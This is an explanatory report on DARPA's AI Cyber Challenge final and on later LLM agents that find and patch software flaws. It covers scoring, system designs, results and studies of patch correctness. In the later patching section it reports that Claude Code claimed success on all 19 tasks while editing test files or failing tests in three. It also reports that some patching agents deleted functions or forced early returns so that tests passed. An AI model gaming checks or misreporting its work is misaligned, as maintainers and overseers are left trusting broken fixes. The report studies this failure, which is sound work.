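The projects ranged from libexif, a library of 16,000 lines that reads information stored in photographs, to Wireshark, a network analyzer with 4.9 million lines. A system might receive eight challenges at once. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the scored round. Some challenges contained no planted flaw, unlike in 2016, when every program had one.

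The scope was still narrower than that of real security work. The competition counted only crashes that an input could cause through a supplied harness, and a separate set of challenges without harnesses earned no points.

### Scoring

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets these values:

| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
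| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a warning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct report linking proof, patch and warning | 7 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the points roughly reflect how much time each submission saves a developer. A patch is worth three times as much as a proof because a developer given only a proof still has to make the repair. A linked report earns half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to a warning. If any link is wrong, the report loses points instead, because a developer would waste time untangling it.

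Proofs and patches lose value steadily over the challenge:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time left / (2 × total time)

The total for each challenge is then multiplied by a penalty for inaccuracy. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions on that challenge that were correct,

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Because of the fourth power, the penalty is very small for a mostly accurate system and large for a mostly inaccurate one. A system that is right 90% of the time loses 0.01% of its points. The loss rises to about 6% at 50% accuracy, 13% at 40%, and 41% at 20%.

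Suppose a system has six hours to scan one change. It submits a proof after an hour and a half, when the time multiplier is 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. It submits a patch at three hours, when the multiplier is 0.75, and earns 4.5. Linking the two adds half their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. The system also submitted three patches that fixed nothing. Three of its six submissions (the proof, the working patch and the link) were correct, so *r* is 0.5, the accuracy multiplier is 0.9375, and the final score is 8.79.

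The system therefore lost about 0.6 of a point for three useless patches. That penalty is probably too small to reflect the burden on a volunteer maintainer who receives three useless patches with every good one.

Some teams designed their systems around this leniency. Theori, Lacrosse and a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain submitted patches for possible flaws that their systems could not trigger. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), based on interviews with the finalists, reports that Theori allowed up to two such guesses for each patch backed by a proof. In the example above, two wrong guesses in place of the three useless patches would lose a team only 0.24 of a point, while a correct guess would add about 3 even at the deadline. Two guesses would therefore raise the expected score even if each had only a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Shellphish, Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta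 submitted no such guesses, and Team Atlanta switched off its system's ability to make them.

The rules tolerated some failures. A patch that broke the project's own tests scored nothing but did not lower accuracy, since developers routinely try a change, see a test fail and try again. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not lower accuracy either, but only the last one counted, and it was worth less because it came later. Surplus patches, however, did lower accuracy.

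A patch earned points only if it stopped every crash that any known proof caused through the same flaw, including proofs from rival teams. A patch that blocked only the input its author had seen would often fail. This rule tested patches much harder than the 2016 final had, and it brought back a little of the direct competition between teams. Trail of Bits built its system to look for proofs that might break other teams' patches.

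The new rules banned patches like those that had earned points in the 2015 qualifier by making a program shut down in an orderly way. In DARPA's example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and the patch removes every instruction that releases memory. The organizers reviewed the patches after the round, partly by hand, because automatic tests can miss this kind of cheating.

### Finding a flaw

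All seven systems began much as their predecessors had, by running many fuzzers in parallel. But a fuzzer that changes random bytes does badly with structured input. A randomly altered database query, for example, is usually invalid, and the program rejects it before running any of the code after the first check.

Six teams therefore had language models write starting inputs for the fuzzers. Each team's model read the harness, worked out what kind of data the harness expected, and wrote a short Python script to generate that data. The teams asked for a script rather than the input itself, presumably because a script can calculate details such as lengths and checksums exactly. The fuzzer then altered these inputs as usual. Shellphish went further with a component called Grammar Guy, which had a model write the rules of an input format and revise them based on which code the fuzzer had not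 yet reached.

Models also helped when a fuzzer got stuck. Four systems could show a model a branch that no input had taken and prompt it for an input that would. Symbolic execution had done this in 2016 by solving equations, but only Team Atlanta among the seven finalists still used it.

The other way to find flaws relied on agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop: it chooses a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, reads the output and decides what to do next. Five systems first drew up a list of suspect places in the code, using static-analysis tools and models together, and then filtered out the likely false alarms. Five had agents that tried to build a triggering input. (The two groups overlap but are not identical, since Lacrosse used its suspects only to write patches, and Trail of Bits let its agents choose where to look as they went.)

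Three teams split the work of building an input that triggers a bug into two jobs. Suppose an image viewer overflows a buffer when it copies a photograph's caption. One agent works out how to reach the copying code, which may need a valid file header followed by a caption block. Another works out that the caption has to be longer than 256 characters. If the sanitizer then confirms the overflow, the input serves as proof of the bug.

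Each method could use the other's results. An agent's failed attempts could still help the fuzzers, because an input that almost triggers a flaw may need only a few changed bytes. Three systems also gave their agents records of which code the fuzzers had reached.

### Repairing it

A proof started the repair loop, which had the same basic shape in all seven systems.

The first step was to find the root cause, and four teams used a separate component for this. A program often crashes at a different line from the one that contains the flaw. For example, it may calculate a length wrongly in one file and overflow a buffer in another. Adding a check at the point of the crash would leave the wrong length for other code to use. Three of the four teams compared several proofs of the same flaw to locate the cause more reliably.

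A model then wrote a patch, working from the sanitizer's report and any code it looked up. Some systems also gave it the triggering input or let it inspect the program as it ran. The system compiled the patched program and reran the proof to see whether the crash was gone. All but one team also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. Five systems had a model analyze the failure before the retry.

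A patch that passes all these checks can still be wrong. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's repair system, calls such patches "plausible" rather than correct. Most teams retested patches against more proofs before submitting, to try to catch some of these errors, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program to see whether the flaw could still cause a crash.

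The last step was to remove duplicates. A fuzzer may report dozens of crashes with a single cause, and a system that submitted a patch for each would lower its accuracy. Suppose there are three crashes. One patch stops the first and second, another stops the second and third, and a third patch stops all three. Only the third patch is worth submitting. Four systems worked out the smallest set of patches that covered every known proof.

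Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits submitted patches immediately, while Shellphish waited at least an hour in case a better patch turned up. On a six-hour challenge, waiting an hour lowered each patch's score by half a point.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori placed first, second and third, and their systems divided the work between models and older tools quite differently. The spending figures below come from Trail of Bits (2025) and cover the scored round.

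| | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | RoboDuck (Theori) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Many independent methods | Fuzzing with inputs written by models | Agents investigating suspected bugs |
| Patching | Eight different agents | Four agents in a fixed sequence | One agent that questions another about the code |
| Spent on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spent on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |

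Researchers at Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung built Atlantis. They aimed to include any method that found something the others missed. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes separate bug-finding modules for C, for Java and for both languages together. The team planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each whole-project challenge and 3,000 for each code-change challenge, which had less time. It set aside about three-quarters of its model budget for finding flaws and a quarter for fixing them.

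Atlantis had eight patching agents, including two existing open-source coding tools, Aider and SWE-Agent. It ran several sequences of agents in parallel, each beginning with the agents that had most often produced correct patches in development. Running all the agents at once and taking the first patch to pass the tests would have favored the wrong ones, because some of the fastest tended to delete functions or make them return early. The sequences used models from different companies so that one company's usage limits could not stall them all.

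Atlantis also used its patches to identify duplicate crashes. When a new crash came in, it reran the input on versions of the program it had already patched. If one of those versions didn't crash, Atlantis dropped the new crash as a duplicate. This takes little compute and avoids guessing from the crash report whether two crashes share a cause. But it depends on the patch being right, because a patch that disabled half the program would make many unrelated crashes look like duplicates.

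Atlantis was the only finalist to run a model that its team had trained further for the contest. The model, a small version of Meta's Llama, picked out the code that a patching agent needed to read.

Buttercup gave models much less freedom. Trail of Bits' engineers broke the job into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. For patching, one agent found the root cause, another chose a strategy, another wrote the code, and the last analyzed any failure and advised the others. The team believed that mid-priced models would be good enough because the problem was divided so finely. According to Trail of Bits' *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge · 2nd place · Open source*, Buttercup used no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

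Such a design is easier to run elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) announced a version for an ordinary laptop, and Help Net Security's *Buttercup* lists a minimum of eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Users still have to pay an AI company for the models.

RoboDuck gave its models the most freedom of the three. The whole system was built around a list of possible bugs. Infer, a static-analysis tool from Meta, and other sources supplied thousands of candidates, most of them false. A model classified each one, and the system used the probability that the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence that took little compute. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* follows one weak report of a buffer overflow through the steps after classification. An agent checked the report and added detail, then three agents tried in parallel to trigger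 the bug. One succeeded with an input containing about 64,000 copies of the letter A, and the system stopped the other two.

Theori (2025) says that RoboDuck was the only finalist that could produce a proof from start to finish without fuzzing or symbolic execution, although it also ran fuzzers. RoboDuck also used its list of candidates to judge the organizers' warnings. It at first rejected any warning that matched nothing on the list, and changed its verdict if evidence turned up later. Atlantis and Buttercup endorsed a warning only when they had a matching proof, so they could never earn points for recognizing a false alarm, which is much of what a developer wants from such a tool.

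### A week without an operator

The teams lost access to their own systems when a round opened. Mayhem had broken down partway through the 2016 final after only short practice runs. This time the organizers held three unscored rounds between April and June 2025. The first had 2 challenges, while the third had 30 and the same time limits as the final.

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and the systems had to keep themselves running for about 143 hours. Team Atlanta treated staying in operation as a goal in its own right. Its patching system had a coordinator that distributed crashes among many separate workers, so one worker could run out of memory or lose its connection without stopping the others. If one agent failed on a crash, the next in the sequence took over.

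## The AI Cyber Challenge final: what was found, fixed and missed

On 8 August 2025 Andrew Carney, who managed the AI Cyber Challenge for DARPA, announced its results at the DEF CON hacking conference. According to his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each success cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

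DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63 after the competition's administrator recounted them, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems had found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, so the correction raised the shares from the 77% and 61% announced on stage to 86% and 68%. DARPA did not say which seven flaws it had dropped, or why. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%, but the projects, budgets and rules changed between the two rounds, as did the systems.

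Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database, also count 63 planted flaws, a few of which were real flaws that the organizers found while preparing the challenges. They list 25 other real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched, whereas DARPA announced 18 in August, with 11 patched. They don't explain the difference, but DARPA released its figures about five weeks after the scored round, when the organizers were still reporting flaws to maintainers, so later checking may have added the rest. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java projects, and three of them fixed flaws that the systems had never managed to trigger. The systems patched none of the six real flaws they had found in C.

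The $152 average covers every kind of success, including correct verdicts on warnings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' data, which exclude duplicates, contain about 430 correct submissions, or roughly $840 each. Repeated proofs probably explain much of the gap, since one system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Correct patches cost more. Team Atlanta's system spent $103,300 and produced 31, about $3,300 each, while Theori's spent $31,800 and produced 20, about $1,600 each. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws, but not the two years of engineering or the maintainers' time. The 45-minute average also excludes maintainers' time, because it only runs until the system submits its patch.

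### What decided the ranking

| Team | Final score | Correct patches, of those counted | Points lost to inaccuracy | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
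| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept running. The organizers released the challenges in seven batches over the 143 hours. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but Trail of Bits' score flattened after the third batch and Theori's after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a challenge in the third batch, built on the network analyzer Wireshark, was responsible. Each of its 47 harnesses takes up about 21 GB once compiled, so a system that built them all needed about a terabyte of disk space. This is only a hypothesis, because the teams chose which logs to send to the organizers.

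Other systems failed in more ordinary ways. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory early and never recovered. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug, an academic team, scored second highest for finding flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available. Atlantis also failed silently on every challenge that used Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

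According to *AIxCC Final and Team Atlanta*, the team also fixed a flaw in Atlantis before the round. To protect harnesses, a rule stopped the system from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, a last test showed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so the rule would have blocked every patch to those projects. The team learned afterward that the scored challenges did not use those names.

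The team had planned for such failures by keeping Atlantis's three bug-finding systems largely separate. One made heavy changes to each program at compile time so that its fuzzer could steer toward suspect code. Another made no such changes, so it could keep working if an unusual project broke the first.

Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of penalties for wrong submissions. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. Theori then lost 16.3 points, finished third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. The rules penalized each challenge separately, and Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the system generated many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

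The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which methods worked best. A low score could result from weak methods or from an operational failure such as a full disk, and the logs often don't show which. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Many of them belong to Team Atlanta, which won, so they had little reason to understate the winner's technical lead.

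### What language models added to fuzzing

To test how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing after the contest, without a language model, and found 34 of the 63. But the fuzzers had an advantage over the contest systems. The researchers ran them only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, gave each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours, and combined the results of three runs. In the contest, each system had 301 harnesses to choose from, with no advance information about which ones led to a flaw.

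The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs in the contest often required input with a complex structure, and many of their flaws made them hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organizers made some of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test whether the systems could patch them and tell them apart.

The contest systems solved 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, yet each solved several of these flaws. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where a system had to scan a single code change. A model could read the change, identify what had become unsafe and write an input to reach it. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older method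 that steers a fuzzer toward chosen code, but on these challenges they found nothing that the other teams had missed.

Some of the 22 required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded interactive form. Others could be reached only after the input went through a transformation such as decompression. Random changes to a compressed file usually break it, but a model can write a script that builds the dangerous data and then compresses it.

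Systems also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tested the input only once discarded it. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer for arithmetic errors, and only Trail of Bits handled it correctly. The networking tool shadowsocks had five separate overflows in one function. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one flaw.

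Nine planted flaws were never found. Both the contest systems and the laboratory fuzzers missed two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data. Triggering one of them required an input that was correct after AES encryption and a change of text encoding. Models made small errors at each step, and one wrong character spoils the result. They might have done better if they had run each step as code and checked the output.

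A harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. The hangs produced almost identical reports, so systems merged them as duplicates. The easiest flaw to trigger also kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached the others. A person would probably have fixed that flaw first and then continued fuzzing, but no system tried this.

Repair failed for related reasons. The contest systems failed to fix seven of the Java flaws, as did two patching agents that Zhang and colleagues tested afterward. Four of these flaws were infinite loops. A memory error comes with a report that names a line of code, but a repair agent has much less to start from when a program never finishes.

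### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The two agents in that laboratory test were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis. Both used a model from before the final, so it could not have learned the contest's answers. For each flaw, the agents received a working proof and the sanitizer's report. The researchers kept the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two experts then read each one and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

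The two top-ranked systems did better in the contest, where 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of those from Trail of Bits' Buttercup were wrong. The comparison is rough because contest systems could choose which patches to submit. The more accurate systems had added checks such as further proofs, brief fuzzing or criticism by a model. Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right, though Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and easier flaws partly explain this.

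*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one wrong patch for a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. In mruby, a compiler turns a Ruby program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function, the compiler passes the arguments one by one if there are 14 or fewer, but must pack them into a single array if there are 15 or more.

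In one kind of call, the compiler adds two values to the ordinary arguments. It should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, which make 15 values in total, but one line of the compiler compared the number of ordinary arguments with 14 instead. A call with exactly 13 ordinary arguments therefore sent 15 values unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated the values as packed and used the first one as the address of an array. It then read memory it should not have read, and the sanitizer reported a crash in the virtual machine.

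The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. A coding agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, so that the virtual machine would stop if the first value was not an array. The reported crash went away, but the patch had two faults:

- Other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and had no such check, so a similar call could still crash the program.
- If the first argument happened to be an array, the check let it through. The virtual machine then unpacked that array as if it were the full list of arguments, and the program carried on with the wrong data.

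The second fault causes no crash, so neither a sanitizer nor a rerun of the original proof would detect it. A test that made a call with 13 arguments, the first of them an array, would detect it, but projects rarely have a test that specific.

Researchers in automatic program repair knew of this problem long before language models could write patches. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 paper by Qi and colleagues for the finding that patches can pass their tests and still be incorrect. *DynaFix* (2025) cites a 2016 paper by Tan and colleagues on how test suites that cover too little of a program lead researchers to count wrong patches as correct. A fix has to work for every input the program might receive, but each test checks only one. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the same point about rerunning proofs, since a patch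 can pass every rerun while the flaw stays reachable by another path. Expert review catches more of these errors, but it is slow, and one person needed about a week to check each laboratory agent's patches for the 63 flaws.

In early 2026, members of Team Atlanta repeated the test with newer models. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) sorts the resulting 145 wrong patches by fault. The counts add up to more than 145 because some patches had more than one fault.

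| What was wrong | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patch changed what the program does | 55 | A new check made a function return early and skip later steps |
| It treated the symptom | 38 | The patch enlarged a buffer but left the wrong length calculation |
| Its check was too weak | 28 | A limit on memory requests still allowed enormous ones |
| It relied on an unsuitable function or type | 15 | Wireshark still trusted a length that the sender of a packet controls |
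| It chose the wrong remedy | 15 | The logging library Log4j allowed some remote lookups when it should have allowed none |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | |

A study cited in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* found that about 12% of security patches written by human developers were defective, including 5% that introduced a new flaw. Atlantis's 16% is not far above that, but the two figures cover patches for different flaws, judged by different reviewers. A maintainer can also question a colleague about a patch, and may know which parts of that colleague's work to check more carefully.

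### Automated patching in 2026

Newer models fixed more of the contest's flaws. In 2025 Claude Code correctly fixed 33 of the 63. By February 2026 the best of ten combinations of model and coding tool fixed about 45, and the weakest fixed about 36. Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool. However, each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little.

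Team Atlanta also had a model choose among several agents' patches for the same flaw. On flaws where at least one patch was wrong, this nearly always produced more correct fixes than the best single agent, and otherwise matched it. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten. The team suggests that a poor patch is easier to recognize beside a better one.

Agents' performance depends heavily on where the flaw is. Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks in C and C++ in which, as with mruby, the code that needs fixing is not in any function listed in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code, because agents can reproduce fixes from their training data. On an existing set of public flaws, they had found that about a quarter of agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own.

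The researchers also made the checks stricter. Fuzzers generated variants of each crashing input, and a patch had to stop them all. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to give the same output as a version they had repaired by hand. Across 11 agents, 83% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45% of tasks passed every check. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97% of the crashes and solved 59% of the tasks. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task added only about two percentage points.

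The contest's top three systems, run on the same test with up-to-date models, all solved fewer tasks than the best general-purpose agents. Atlantis solved 48%, Buttercup 43% and Theori's RoboDuck 30%. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to safeguards designed for weaker models, such as one that lets an Atlantis agent edit only a single function per patch. RoboDuck often quit without producing a patch, but of its patches that stopped the original crash, 64% were fully correct, compared with 61% for Codex. A maintainer who has to read every patch may care more about that share than about the number of tasks solved.

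*Prism* (2026) shows a similar drop with a different system. The system fixed 77 of 92 flaws (84%) from the AI Cyber Challenge, but only 13 of the 21 (62%) where the code that needed fixing did not appear in the crash report.

An agent's own report of success is also unreliable. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on 19 Java flaws from the contest. Claude Code did best, fixing 16, but it reported success on all 19. In the other three cases, the patched program failed its tests or the agent had edited the test files. One of the three was an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. Claude Code stopped after its first change without running all the proofs, while a design based on GPT-5 that was less successful overall fixed the loop. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct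 if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, so an expert might reject some of the 16 as well.

All these tests gave the agent a proof to start from. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents only a project and a description of what an attacker might try, then asked them to find and fix the weaknesses. Their 250 tasks span eight programming languages and 185 types of weakness, including faulty logins and access rules, which the AI Cyber Challenge did not cover. To pass, a patch had to block the researchers' exploits and keep the program working.

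The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the time on a single attempt, at an average cost of $1.85. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 58% of the time for $0.04, which is cheap enough to run on every change to a program. With four attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 produced at least one good patch for 79% of the tasks. The extra attempts would help a maintainer only if they could tell which patch was good, which the researchers could do with hidden tests.

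### Using the systems after the contest

Carney told reporters he hoped developers would use the technology while still writing software, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. All seven teams released their code, and DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes for applying it to software that critical infrastructure depends on.

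*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven systems and found that, more than six months later, they were still mostly unusable outside the teams that built them. The teams had written their systems for the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Four teams, including Trail of Bits with its laptop edition of Buttercup, had published a version or a guide for running their systems locally. Even then, nobody could combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher without rewriting one of them.

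Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS, a free platform, to solve both problems. It runs such systems on a single computer, each in its own container with a fixed share of processors and memory and a spending limit for language models. The systems exchange inputs, proofs and patches through a shared folder, so one can patch a flaw that another has found. The platform accepts any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, but for other projects someone must write a harness first.

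The researchers moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding parts to the platform, and each took between one and about four days of work. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, with 16 processor cores and at most $50 for models per project. Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them highly severe. The models cost at most $400 in total, or $40 per bug, not counting the computer or the researchers' time.

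Atlantis also wrote the patches. OSS-CRS rebuilt each project with its patch, reran the proof and ran the project's tests. The researchers then reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers. When the researchers published their results in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports.

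## Language models hunting bugs in real software, 2024 to early 2026

The contest systems were hard to run elsewhere, but their central idea, a language model that uses tools to look for flaws, was easy to reuse. Google had been applying it to ordinary software since 2024. Its agent, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team for finding zero-days. It works with a copy of a program's source code and a few tools, including a code browser and a debugger.

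The AI Cyber Challenge led to Big Sleep's first find in real software. During the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a bug in SQLite, a small database engine built into many other programs. According to Google Project Zero (2024), the Big Sleep team then chose SQLite to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

People prepared the task by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code, removing the trivial ones, and giving the agent a change and the developers' description of it. The agent had to look for related problems the developers had not fixed. The team chose this narrow task because attackers often exploit close variants of flaws developers have already patched, and because a model does better with a definite starting point.

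The successful run used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro and shows the usual loop for such agents:

1. The agent read the change and the functions around it.
2. It formed a suspicion that SQLite mishandled some search conditions on virtual tables, which look like tables to the user but are produced by code.
3. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test never reached the suspect code, because it needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite lacked.
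4. It searched the source for a virtual table that was built in, found one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a new query.
5. The query crashed the program. The agent traced the cause and wrote a report.

An agent discards a suspected bug if it can't produce a test that triggers it. Here the agent triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for.

SQLite normally numbers a table's columns from zero, but it uses −1 to stand for the row's own identifier. One function didn't account for the −1. It subtracted 1, used the resulting −2 as a position in a list, and so wrote to memory before the start of the list. Google's test copy had a self-check that stopped the program at this point, but ordinary copies don't, and an attacker could probably have exploited the error.

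Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users did not have to install a fix.

SQLite's existing fuzzing had not caught the flaw. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out this virtual table, and another harness contained an older version of the function that lacked the error. Project Zero then ran the fuzzer AFL on the right program for 150 hours of processor time and found nothing. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for one specific target would probably find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep.

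In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 reports of flaws in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced each flaw without help, but a human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*.

### The flaw that attackers were said to have

A month earlier, Walker (2025) had written in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep discovered a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, and that Google stopped an imminent attack. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

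A Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. The analysts passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat-intelligence group, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the analysts already knew, or guessed, which program to search.

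The flaw was in how SQLite handles queries that calculate totals or averages, according to Google's technical advisory, reproduced in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025). SQLite numbered each column in such a query and stored the number in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The number 32,768 became −32,768, and SQLite used it to read and write memory far outside the array.

Public records support part of Google's story. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". That group tracks attackers, which fits Google's account that the search began with traces attackers had left. But the entry gives Big Sleep a smaller role than Walker does.

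SQLite's developers fixed the flaw quickly, though the published dates conflict by a few days. Google's advisory says that Google reported the flaw on 28 June 2025 and that the fix came on 30 June. SQLite's developers date the fix to 27 June and its release to 28 June.

"Critical" looks like too strong a rating for the SQLite flaw. The catalogue entry gives it a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* puts it one level below critical because it is hard to trigger. An attacker must first be able to run database commands of their own choosing, which SQLite's developers say few applications allow. The flaw could still have been useful as one step in a longer attack.

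Google has not named the attackers or described the traces. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to give technical details, so outsiders don't know what information Big Sleep received or how Google decided that an attack was close. Google may have good reason for withholding the details, since publishing the traces would teach the attackers what to hide next time. But outsiders also can't tell how Google knew that Big Sleep had found the flaw the attackers had, and not a different bug in the same program.

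SecurityWeek knew of no report of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in the wild. In April 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded that demonstration code existed for this flaw, but no active exploitation. This doesn't show whether Google stopped an attack either, because the record would look the same if nobody had been about to launch one.

The attackers knew of the flaw first, by Google's own account, but the defenders identified it and got a fix released before the attackers used it. Even after that release, each program with SQLite built in needed its own update. Siemens's part of the catalogue entry, updated in October 2026, lists affected versions of two of its products. Anyone running such a version could still have been attacked after June 2025, by the original group or by someone who had studied the fix.

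The case is fairly good evidence that an agent can help analysts use a vague lead to find a specific flaw soon enough to be useful. But the claim that Google prevented an attack relies on the company's own account. The method needs a lead, so it can't help against attackers who leave no traces.

### Agents that also write the fix

Google built its next agent, CodeMender, to fix security flaws. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, report that open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes in six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. The agent uses a debugger and code search to find the root cause, writes a patch, and then tests it with fuzzing and other tools. A separate model compares the old code with the new and looks for unintended changes in behavior. If it finds any, CodeMender tries again. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending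 it to a project.

CodeMender can also protect code in which nobody has found a flaw. Google used it to annotate parts of libwebp, an image library, with the size of each buffer. The compiler uses these annotations to add checks that prevent attackers from using an overflow to run their own code. In 2023, attackers used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner tapping anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable. Systems in the 2016 contest used the same kind of generic defense, but CodeMender adds it to source code, where a maintainer can read it.

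OpenAI announced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and from whom. It then checks each new change to the code against that model. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no harm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drafts a patch, and a person decides whether to use it.

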